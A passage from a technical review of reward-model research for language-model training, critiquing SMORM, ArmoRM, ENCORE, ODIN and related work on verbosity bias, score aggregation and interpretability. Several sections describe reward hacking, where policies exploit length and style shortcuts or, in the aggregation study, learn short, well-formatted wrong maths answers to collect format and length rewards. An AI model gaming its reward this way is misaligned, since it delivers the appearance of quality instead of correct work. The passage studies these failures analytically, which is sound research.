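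SMORM's gold score kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n. GRM's rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n. ODIN, a method that trains separate scores for quality and length, had a gold score that fell under PPO but rose in best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. This combination improved steadily under PPO but did worse in best-of-n than the preference model alone, presumably because the weak attribute model made the average less accurate.

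GRM and ODIN, which are meant to reduce over-optimisation, look like weak baselines here. Zhang and colleagues say that the averaged pair beat them in both tests. The ordinary preference model beat the averaged pair in best-of-n, so it must have beaten GRM and ODIN there too. Doing better than them is therefore weak evidence that a method reduces over-optimisation. With the 7B backbone, neither ordinary training nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM's gold scores were still higher.

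When the prompts came from the same source as the comparisons, the ordinary model's gold score rose slowly under PPO and then fell, GRM's rose quickly and then fell, and SMORM's rose throughout. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 500 prompts:

| Comparisons and ratings used | SMORM's record against ordinary training | SMORM's record against GRM |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 75.7% wins, 23.8% losses | 69.5% wins, 30.1% losses |
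| 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 71.3% wins, 28.0% losses | 65.7% wins, 33.6% losses |

These margins are too large to be due to chance. But GPT-4o was instructed to consider the "level of detail" of each answer, which would give an advantage to a policy that had merely learned to write more. Zhang and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

The policy trained against SMORM may have written more. Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' answers with SMORM's own attribute head. Optimising against the ordinary reward model raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Optimising against SMORM raised all five. The first result looks like a clear case of a policy exploiting style. The second is harder to interpret because the attribute head shares a backbone with the preference head that trained the policy. An answer that gets an undeserved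 high score from one head may well get one from the other, so a word count would have been more useful.

### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain these results. Theorem 1 relates the preference score $r_S$ to the mean attribute score $r_M$:

$$r_M(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

They conclude that an answer with a high preference score is guaranteed a respectable attribute score, even if nobody looks at the attribute head.

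The proof treats the backbone as fixed and finds the best linear weights for each head. It then splits the averaged attribute weights into a part that points along the preference weights and a remainder. The constant $c$ measures the first part, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the remainder can subtract. To make $c$ non-negative, the theorem assumes that preferred answers get, on average, at least as high a total predicted attribute score as rejected ones. Attributes and preferences probably do agree in this way in HelpSteer2, but the theorem assumes most of what it seems to establish.

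The lower bound also doesn't show which of two answers has the better attributes. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and answers A and B have preference scores of 2 and 1. The theorem guarantees a mean attribute score of at least 0 for A and at least −0.5 for B, but A's actual mean could be 0.1 and B's could be 3.

The floor may also be very low. The proof's $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the difference between preferred and rejected vectors in the direction where it varies least. Vectors with thousands of entries usually hardly vary in some directions, which makes $\varepsilon$ very large. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $c$ or $\varepsilon$ for any trained model.

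More fundamentally, the argument would apply equally well to two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, so it can't explain why training them together helps.

Theorem 2 does address joint training. It says that both heads predict their targets with a smaller mean squared error than either would alone, given enough data. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. Ratings add information about the shared backbone:

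$$I_{\text{joint}} = I_{\text{preference}} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is never negative in any direction. More information means less random variation in the trained parameters and therefore in the scores. This is the same mechanism as in the earlier worked example, where a less noisy reading of quality reduced the weight on length.

The proof's claim that $\Delta$ is strictly positive in every direction is too strong. HelpSteer2 has about 107,000 ratings, and each can inform at most one direction in a space of two billion parameters. The weaker claim, that ratings do not make the estimates more variable, still holds under the theorem's assumptions.

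Those assumptions exclude the problem this method is supposed to solve. The proof splits prediction error into bias, variance and label noise, then assumes the bias is about zero because the model is large enough and trained well enough. But reliance on a shortcut is a bias. If raters favour long answers, more data of every kind makes the model more confident in scoring long answers higher. The theorem also applies to bad attributes, such as verbosity, as easily as to good ones, such as correctness. The gain in information depends on the square of the overlap between the two heads' gradients, so an attribute that runs against the preferences counts as much as one that agrees with them.

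### The missing controls

SMORM may work for reasons that have little to do with attributes. In the main RewardBench tables, the joint model is trained on up to 240,000 rated answers that are not used to train the ordinary model. Perhaps any extra text with decent quality labels would help as much.

Zhang and colleagues partly address this in a smaller experiment with a 3B backbone, where both heads learn from the same pool of text. The average score rose from 52.9 to 56.4 with UltraFeedback, and from 65.8 to 69.6 with Skywork80K and HelpSteer2, so there is still a gain of three to four points without new text. The gain on Chat Hard mostly disappears, falling to 2.7 points in one case and 1.6 in the other, or about 12 and 7 of the 456 pairs. The UltraFeedback improvement came almost entirely from the Reasoning category, which rose from well below chance (36.7) to about chance (49.6). The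 different backbone could explain part of the contrast with the main tables, but these are the fairest comparisons in the paper, and they give little evidence that the model relies less on polished style.

Even with matched text, the joint model gets an additional loss and additional labels, and either could explain a benefit. Shuffling the attribute ratings among the answers would separate the two explanations. If the shuffled ratings helped nearly as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from the extra loss restraining the backbone, which is roughly what GRM does on purpose. If they did not help, the content of the ratings would matter. Zhang and colleagues report that training on 40,000 examples takes about 16 GPU hours, so this control would need little compute, as would repeating each run with several random seeds.

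The optimisation results rely on a learned gold model and GPT-4o. A few hundred blind human comparisons between answers of similar length would cost more, but they would be much better evidence that policies trained with SMORM write better answers.

Some later work keeps the two kinds of training apart. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one 8B reward model trained on 569,000 attribute-rated samples and a separate one trained on 273,000 comparisons. Both use a frozen backbone, so even with joint training, the ratings could not have improved the features behind the preference score. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learns only from human comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Neither paper tests SMORM, but NVIDIA's choice is interesting because the company had invested heavily in attribute ratings.

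### Five attributes against one

NVIDIA ran a cleaner comparison than SMORM's on the value of separate attributes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a 70B Llama backbone, either on all five HelpSteer2 ratings or on helpfulness alone. The prompts, answers and raters were the same. They also trained on the comparisons that the same raters made, multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

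| Training | RewardBench average | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons only | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Comparisons, then helpfulness | 92.2 | 84.9 |

Training on helpfulness alone did slightly better overall, and training on five attributes did slightly better on Chat Hard. The Chat Hard difference is about six pairs, so it is weak evidence that training on attributes protects against polished wrong answers.

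The comparison also favoured the five-attribute model, because Wang and colleagues chose its attribute weights on RewardBench itself, trying every combination from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all. One of those combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so the helpfulness head trained alongside four other attributes can have scored at most 92.4 by itself, the best combination's score. The helpfulness head trained alone scored 93.0. The difference is small and the two runs used different learning rates. Still, if training on the other ratings had noticeably improved the backbone for judging helpfulness, the head trained with them should have scored higher than the one trained alone.

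The bottom half of the table supports another part of SMORM's case, that ratings and real comparisons carry complementary information. Starting comparison training from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings raised the score by a full point, without any new prompts or answers. When Wang and colleagues instead used comparisons converted from the ratings for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than training on helpfulness ratings alone. The order of training mattered because Bradley-Terry training spreads scores over a wide range, roughly from −35 to 5, which is a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

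Combining attribute scores with preferences helps at 70B as well as at 2B, but a single overall rating seems to be enough. NVIDIA did not train the heads jointly, and a larger backbone may have less to learn from extra attributes. Correctness and helpfulness also overlap so heavily in HelpSteer2 that the comparison is weak evidence about attributes with more distinct definitions.

### Does predicting verbosity separate it from quality?

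In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues claim that predicting verbosity helps SteerLM reward models, a type of attribute model, distinguish verbosity from quality. They report no experiment comparing training with and without the verbosity ratings, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

It is doubtful that training on verbosity ratings makes the helpfulness head rely less on length. The ratings can affect that head only through the shared backbone, and nothing in the loss penalizes that head for using length.

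The developer can then give verbosity a negative weight in the final score. Wang and colleagues searched on RewardBench and chose weights of −0.4 for their 70B model and −0.33 for their 340B model. That benchmark's preferred answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so weights chosen this way will tend to penalise verbosity. Wang and colleagues also gave complexity a weight of +0.55 in the 70B model, so its combined score still rewards one kind of elaborate style.

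For subtraction to work, the verbosity head has to recognise verbose answers. Results from Zhang and colleagues on RM-Bench suggest that it may not. For each attribute, they report the average predicted score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. When both answers have the same style, this difference shows how well the head detects quality. Subtracting the Hard difference from the Easy one shows how strongly it responds to elaborate style:

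| Attribute | Quality, attributes only | Quality, SMORM | Style, attributes only | Style, SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.64 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | −0.02 | 1.46 | 0.56 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.63 |

RM-Bench's elaborate answers are longer than its concise ones, so a working verbosity head should have a large positive number in the style columns. The number is zero for the attribute-only model and negative for SMORM. Unless the published figures reverse the sign for this attribute, SMORM's head rates the concise answers as more verbose, and subtracting its score would reward length.

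The correctness results are much more favourable to SMORM. When the correctness head was trained on ratings alone, its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones and changed strongly with style. After joint training, its scores reflected quality and hardly changed with style. This is the best evidence in the paper that combining the two losses can produce a score that does not depend on a shortcut. The evidence is limited because the joint model also learned from 40,000 additional comparisons, and because Zhang and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for the preference head, which they recommend using.

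The lengths of trained policies' answers fit NVIDIA's claim somewhat better. *HelpSteer2* ran PPO against a combination of helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from the five-attribute model, with no penalty on verbosity, and the average answer went from 1,514 characters to 1,497. *HelpSteer2-Preference* started from a policy that averaged 1,729 characters. PPO against the older five-attribute model shortened its answers to 1,506, while PPO against the best comparison-trained model lengthened them to 1,843. However, the two reward models had different backbones, and the comparison-trained one got two rounds of PPO instead of one. The policy trained against it also scored higher on all three measures of answer quality, so some of the extra length may have been worthwhile.

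HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings hardly correlate with length, so a model trained on helpfulness alone might have kept answers just as short. One could test this by training two reward models that differ only in whether training included the verbosity ratings, then comparing their Easy and Hard accuracies. NVIDIA reports that training a 70B attribute model took 24 hours on an eight-GPU machine, so the test would cost far less than collecting the ratings did.

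## Combining attribute scores and checking what they measure

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and safety has to combine them. NVIDIA used fixed weights for its HelpSteer2 models. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, an open reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt and subtracts a penalty for verbosity. ArmoRM did much better on RewardBench than the model it was built from, but it is less clear that its 19 scores measure the attributes they are named after.

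### How ArmoRM combines 19 scores

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze its backbone and fitted 19 linear heads, one per attribute, to ratings from eight public datasets. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a dataset of rated code supply five attributes each, and the other four include a true-or-false safety label. Most answers have ratings from only one dataset, so each head is fitted only to answers rated on its attribute. Similar attributes, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, have separate heads because the raters followed different instructions. With the backbone frozen, fitting the heads is a linear regression that runs on a CPU.

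A small gating network then sets the weights. It reads the backbone's vector at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The idea is that safety should count for more when somebody asks about poisons than when somebody asks about fractions. The gate learns from about a million comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the backbone and heads stay fixed. The final reward is

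$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, v(x,y)\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the weight on score $r_i$, $v$ is the score from HelpSteer's verbosity head, and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty.

The penalty is necessary because most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights cannot subtract it. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, while answer B scores 3.2 and 3. With a penalty of 0.3 per point of verbosity, A gets 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7 and B gets 3.2 − 0.9 = 2.3, so A now ranks higher. Any penalty above 0.1 would reverse the order.

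### What the verbosity penalty guarantees

Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each penalty so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this means

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}.$$

They used a rank correlation, which has no such formula, but the principle is the same.

A penalty that removes a score's correlation with verbosity on one dataset will usually leave some on another, including the responses a policy writes once training has changed its style. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 on the reference data, so that subtracting 0.5 times the verbosity score removes the correlation. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 on a new dataset, the adjusted score still correlates with verbosity at 0.45. If they have a correlation of only 0.2,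 the penalty overcorrects and the adjusted score correlates with verbosity at −0.29.

The combined reward can also favour verbosity on the reference data itself. For example, a score might rise with verbosity on coding prompts and fall with it on chat prompts, so that its overall correlation with verbosity is zero. If the gate uses this score mainly for coding prompts, the combined reward will favour verbose answers to them.

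The penalty also works only if the verbosity head detects verbose answers, and the head that Zhang and colleagues trained on ratings alone did not. The penalty applies to formatting and confident style only where they overlap with verbosity.

### Where ArmoRM's improvement came from

The backbone is the same in both columns of this table, which gives RewardBench accuracies:

| Category | Original reward model | ArmoRM |
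|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Chat Hard and Reasoning account for 5.0 of the 5.4 points gained. Better backbone features cannot explain any of this, because the backbone did not change. For a given prompt, ArmoRM's reward is just a different linear reading of the same vector $h(x,y)$:

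$$R(x,y) = \Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i w_v)\Big]\cdot h(x,y) + \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_v$ are the weights of head $i$ and the verbosity head. The information needed to get about 53 more of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right was therefore already in the vectors, and the original head made poor use of it. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same in image classifiers when they retrained only the last layer.

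The attribute ratings may not have been necessary for this result, because the gate also learned from a million comparisons, and an ordinary head retrained on those comparisons might have gained as much. Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not report this control or separate the effects of the heads, the gate and the penalty. Some of the Reasoning gain may also come from similarity to the training data, since RewardBench's maths pairs and 80,000 of the gate's training pairs come from the same collection of maths solutions.

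The gate's contribution appears to vary a lot in other models. Gating added 9.1 points over equal weights in Zhang and colleagues' 7B model, but only half a point in a test of safety scores described below.

### Weighting scores by their entropy

Fixed weights are easier to inspect than a gate, but the developer has to find good ones. NVIDIA searched for its weights on RewardBench itself, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, object that this risks leaking the test data into the model. Their method, ENCORE, needs only the ratings. It computes the entropy of each score's distribution over the training answers,

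$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers with rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Each score's weight is then proportional to $e^{-H_k/2}$, so a score with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a score with an entropy of 2.

Li and colleagues had a Llama model rate both answers in 70,000 safety comparisons on ten rules, such as avoiding stereotypes and protecting personal data. For each rule, they measured how often the answer that people preferred got the higher rating. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. It was −0.89 in a separate test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. They then combined the same ten learned scores in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench's safety pairs:

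| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 86.0% |
| Entropy (ENCORE) | 88.5% |

ENCORE's lead over equal weights is about 22 of 740 pairs, and 17 of those come from one subset of 136 pairs. The reported lead is larger on a second backbone (83.1% against 77.7%), but ENCORE's row in those results seems to contain an error. Its five subset accuracies are identical to those of a different ENCORE model on the first backbone, and they give an average of 87.3%, not 83.1%.

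The theory behind the method is also weak. Li and colleagues prove that a rule which does not rate better answers higher will get almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training, and they equate such rules with those that have maximal entropy. But a rule with maximal entropy can still rate better answers higher. A perfect judge that gave every answer its percentile rank in quality would use all ratings equally often, and so have maximal entropy, yet it would get every comparison right. *ENCORE* (2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, calls entropy a smooth proxy for informativeness. This is a claim about typical scores, and it needs testing on each new set of attributes.

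The correlation may be specific to safety rules. One of the rules with notably high entropy was "The response should condemn violence", which makes little sense for most prompts, so the rating model was probably guessing. If so, high entropy would detect rules that often do not apply. On HelpSteer2, the method would probably give coherence a high weight because its ratings hardly vary, even though raters initially agreed less on coherence than on any other attribute. The method also does not prevent a low-entropy score from depending on length.

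### When adding up the rewards causes the hacking

Accurate scores can still produce reward hacking if the developer combines them badly. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4B Qwen model on maths problems with three rewards between 0 and 1: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for staying within a length limit. Simple rules computed all three, so there was no learned reward model with shortcuts to exploit. The problem is visible in the sums:

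| Answer | Correct | Format | Length | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, but badly formatted and too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, but well formatted and short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Right, well formatted and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the policy can earn two thirds of the maximum reward from format and length alone, without answering correctly. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Once most sampled answers were short and wrong, the policy had few correct answers to learn from and had difficulty recovering.

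Average accuracy on three maths tests was 55.9% before training and 37.5% after training with equal weights. Training with the weights in the last column, which favour correctness, gave 45.9%. Even with those weights, a badly formatted right answer only scores the same as a well formatted wrong one. Raising the correctness weight above 1.5 while keeping the same total would rank every right answer above every wrong one, which seems like the first thing to try.

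Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average lags behind the others, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. This raised accuracy to 60.7%. Equal weights did far less damage with PPO (54.3% accuracy) than with GRPO, the algorithm in the main experiment, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. For a 7B model that began with much lower accuracy, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%.

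This adaptive scheme gives more weight to a variable reward, whereas ENCORE usually gives it less. Either can be right, depending on why the reward varies. Training should focus on maths problems that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, so variation in a checked-answer reward is a reason to give it more weight. But a learned safety score should get less weight if it varies because its rule doesn't apply.

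Reweighting gave a small benefit when Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores as rewards. The average rose from 78.9 to 79.5 for one policy and from 81.0 to 81.6 for another, because the three scores mostly rise and fall together, leaving little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM's own scores also served as the test, so any gains from errors in those scores would count as improvements. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting rewards does not validate them.

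### Testing whether a safety score measures safety

ArmoRM's safety head predicts whether raters would label an answer safe. If most safe answers in its training data were refusals, the head could predict the labels well by detecting refusals. RewardBench can expose this because its safety pairs include harmless questions that sound dangerous, for which the right answer is a helpful one. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on their safety comparisons, and it chose correctly on 99.3% of the pairs that called for a refusal but on only 13.6% of the pairs with harmless questions. The model had mostly learned to prefer refusals, so the first figure alone would overstate how well it recognised danger.

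An audit of named scores can start by computing the correlations between heads across answers to the same prompt. Human ratings of different attributes also correlate, partly because of the halo effect, so a high correlation between heads is not necessarily a fault. Two heads are suspect if they correlate much more strongly than the ratings they were trained on, after allowing for noise in those ratings. The developer should also check each head's correlation with length among answers that people rated equally on the attribute. If longer answers still get higher correctness scores, the correctness head is probably using length.

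Pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute give a more direct test. Suppose three kinds of edit changed the scores as follows, in standard deviations of each score:

| Edit | Correctness score | Coherence score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one fact false | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Scramble the order of the sentences | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Replace a harmless full answer with a refusal | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

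These invented results would show that the correctness head responds to poor organisation as well as to false facts. They would also show that the safety head rewards refusals even when the request is harmless, so it would need new labels before use.

If an edit changes a score unexpectedly, the developer can investigate the cause by intervening on the backbone, which means replacing or removing part of the model's internal activity and measuring how the score changes. This part of the audit takes the most resources and is the hardest to interpret, as tests on ArmoRM illustrate.

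### Interventions on ArmoRM and a single-score model

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduced a software library for studying the internals of reward models and applied it to ArmoRM and a Skywork model that outputs a single score. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each of these 64 components adds to the final vector. Because the head is linear, the score is an exact sum of 64 contributions. Calculating these contributions is called linear attribution. The components with the largest contributions are not necessarily the parts of the model responsible for the score.

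Activation patching tests this by intervention. Nadaf ran a model on the preferred answer, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer, and recorded how far the score moved. The table gives the rank correlation across the 64 components between the size of each component's contribution and the effect of patching it:

| Pair from | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
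| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Linear attribution did not predict which components affected the score when patched. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest attributed contribution (5.6 points), but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block moved the score by 30.3 points.

This evidence is weak because each row comes from a single pair of answers. The patching results are also hard to interpret. Preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness category typically differed by 6.4 points on Skywork, so a change of 30 points is more likely to come from disrupting the model's processing than from transferring whatever made one answer better. This is especially likely when patching early layers, because all later layers depend on them. Still, the results are a good reason not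 to assume that an attribute's share of the reward measures how much that attribute caused it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. Those percentages would be arithmetically correct, but the helpfulness part might itself depend on length.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the models' vectors that correspond to named concepts, by contrasting answers with and without each concept. On Skywork, the cosine similarity with the head's weights was 0.26 for the "confidence" direction and 0.25 for the "hedging" direction. Moving an answer's vector along either direction raised its score by a similar amount. Hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence, so at least one of these directions probably captures something else, such as a general property of well-written answers.

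A comparison of the two models' internal organisation has a similar problem. The ten components with the largest contributions overlapped by 82% to 100% across categories on Skywork, but by only 43% to 67% on ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes this difference to ArmoRM's 19 separate scores. But ArmoRM's backbone came from a single-score model and stayed frozen, so the attribute ratings cannot have created specialised components in it. The analysis also replaced the 19 heads with their average, which leaves out the gate and the verbosity penalty.

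### How named scores carry other information

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in image classifiers. In 2020, Koh et al. introduced concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the final label from those concepts alone. In 2021, Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. found that the concept scores also carried information unrelated to the named concepts, which researchers call leakage.

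*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets better at labelling people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such a score can still be accurate. If every young person scores above 0.5 and everyone else scores below it, the difference between 0.71 and 0.78 can carry other information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that projecting data onto a few concept directions preserves some of its other structure. ArmoRM performs this kind of projection when it reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to 19 scores.

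The order of training affects how much leakage to expect. ArmoRM fits its heads first and its gate afterwards, so the gate can use information that has leaked into the scores but cannot add more. In joint training, the loss for the final label can also change the concept scores. If extra information about length helps to predict preferences, joint training can push it into a score named "correctness".

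*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a predicted concept carries more information about the final label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ its prediction and $Y$ the label. In the other form, a predicted concept carries extra information about the other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both into numerical scores.

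A model can have a low leakage score without being readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed these scores for four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the label directly from the image without using its concepts. A reward model could fail in the same way if it had attribute heads with little leakage but a separate preference head that did not use them.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. A developer could similarly check whether a reward model's predicted attributes identify the preferred answer better than human ratings of the same attributes do. If they do, the cause might be leakage, but human ratings are noisy, and a head trained on thousands of them may be more consistent than one rater. The paper also notes that replacing a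 leaking score with the correct value can make the final prediction worse, because this removes useful information along with the error.

Havasi and colleagues (2022) proposed one remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc limit on how much information gets through. Rounding would suit a score such as "contains a false claim" better than it would suit helpfulness, because there a reward model needs to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

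Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this type in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. They criticised ArmoRM because its attributes repeat one another, its ratings are unevenly distributed across datasets, its backbone had already been trained on the same preference data, and nobody had evaluated its individual scores. For their own model, they had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was better on each of ten attributes. They also developed a way to choose the most informative labels to collect next. This improved the accuracy of the attribute scores faster than collecting labels at random, but the accuracy of the predicted preferences stayed about the same.

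Separate scores still have practical advantages. A developer can remove a faulty score, change the scores' weights for a new use, or see that an answer lost because of its safety score. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty was possible only because verbosity had its own head. But a head is named after the labels it was trained on, and it may have learned to detect something else.

The gate's weights can also mislead. If two helpfulness scores are nearly identical, the gate can move weight from one to the other with little change to the reward, so a large weight on one of them means little. The greatest danger is that a team skips testing for over-refusal because its reward model has a safety score. Named scores make a reward model easier to test, but if nobody runs the tests, an unlabelled score is probably safer because people trust it less.

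### Finding readable factors without attribute labels

The Bayesian non-negative reward model of Duan and colleagues tries to make the parts of a reward readable without paying for attribute ratings. It learns from ordinary comparisons and writes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\quad \Phi_k \ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly an answer activates factor $k$ and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight for all answers. The training loss adds a small penalty that encourages most of these numbers to be close to zero, so that only a few factors determine each score. The backbone trains along with the factors. For an 8B model, this made training only 1.3% slower.

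Accuracy improved about as much as it did with attribute ratings. On a Gemma 2B backbone with 40,000 comparisons, the average RewardBench score rose from 64.5 to 72.5. SMORM, which also used 20,000 human-rated answers, reached 71.0 in a similar set-up. SMORM scored slightly higher on Chat Hard (44.1 against 43.3), but both remained below chance.

The evidence on shortcuts is mixed. The correlation between score and length fell sharply, as described earlier, but the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench grew:

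| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 61.7% | 33.6% | 42.8 points |
| Non-negative factors | 82.9% | 62.1% | 36.3% | 46.6 points |

The new model is more accurate in all three columns, but it still picks the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time when that answer has an elaborate style. Part of the fall in correlation may come from how scores vary between prompts, which doesn't affect how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt. The gap also includes the effect of formatting. By the split test, the model relies on style at least as much as before.

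The factors have no names, so Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the ones with the largest weights, based on the answers that activated them. They report seven recurring families, including safety refusals, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance, and say these reappear across random seeds, models and datasets. However, three of the seven families are missing from at least one of the four repeat runs. In two of those runs, one factor appears under both safety refusals and unsafe compliance, which are nearly opposites.

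Activations and weights cannot be negative, so a factor can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. If a factor with a positive weight really detected unsafe compliance or meaningless output, the model would be rewarding those things. Either the reward model has a serious flaw or GPT-5's description of the factor is wrong, and testing the factor on controlled pairs could show which. A developer who leaves out attribute ratings doesn't have to collect them, but still has to find out what each factor measures.

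## Labelling the shortcut itself and building controlled pairs

Attribute ratings give a reward model a better measure of quality, but they reduce its reliance on length only indirectly, through training. A developer can also label the shortcut itself. A related approach is to build training pairs that control for the shortcut. If two answers differ in accuracy but not in length, length can't explain why one of them won.

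Two of the methods below bring the correlation between score and length close to zero, but they improve accuracy much less on pairs where the shortcut favours the wrong answer.

### One head for length and one for everything else

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on one backbone. During training, an answer's score is the sum of a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum. Two further terms determine what each head learns:

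$$|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_Q\cdot w_L|,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation across the answers in a training batch. The first term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The second pushes the two heads to read perpendicular directions of the backbone's vector. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would be a cheap way to satisfy both, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of the weight vectors. After training they discard the length head and give the policy only $r_Q$.

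The length head is useful during training even though nobody uses its output later. If raters favour long answers, some part of the model has to account for that preference. When the length head accounts for it, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the quality head less to reward length.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model on 22,065 human comparisons. In their test set, the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy slipped from 70.1% to 69.2%. The split test gives a less flattering picture:

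| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 points |
| ODIN without the perpendicular term | 83.3% | 44.8% | 38.5 points |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 points |

ODIN still does worse than chance when the preferred answer is the shorter one. The average of the two accuracies rises only from about 63% to 64%, so ODIN mostly moved errors from one group to the other.

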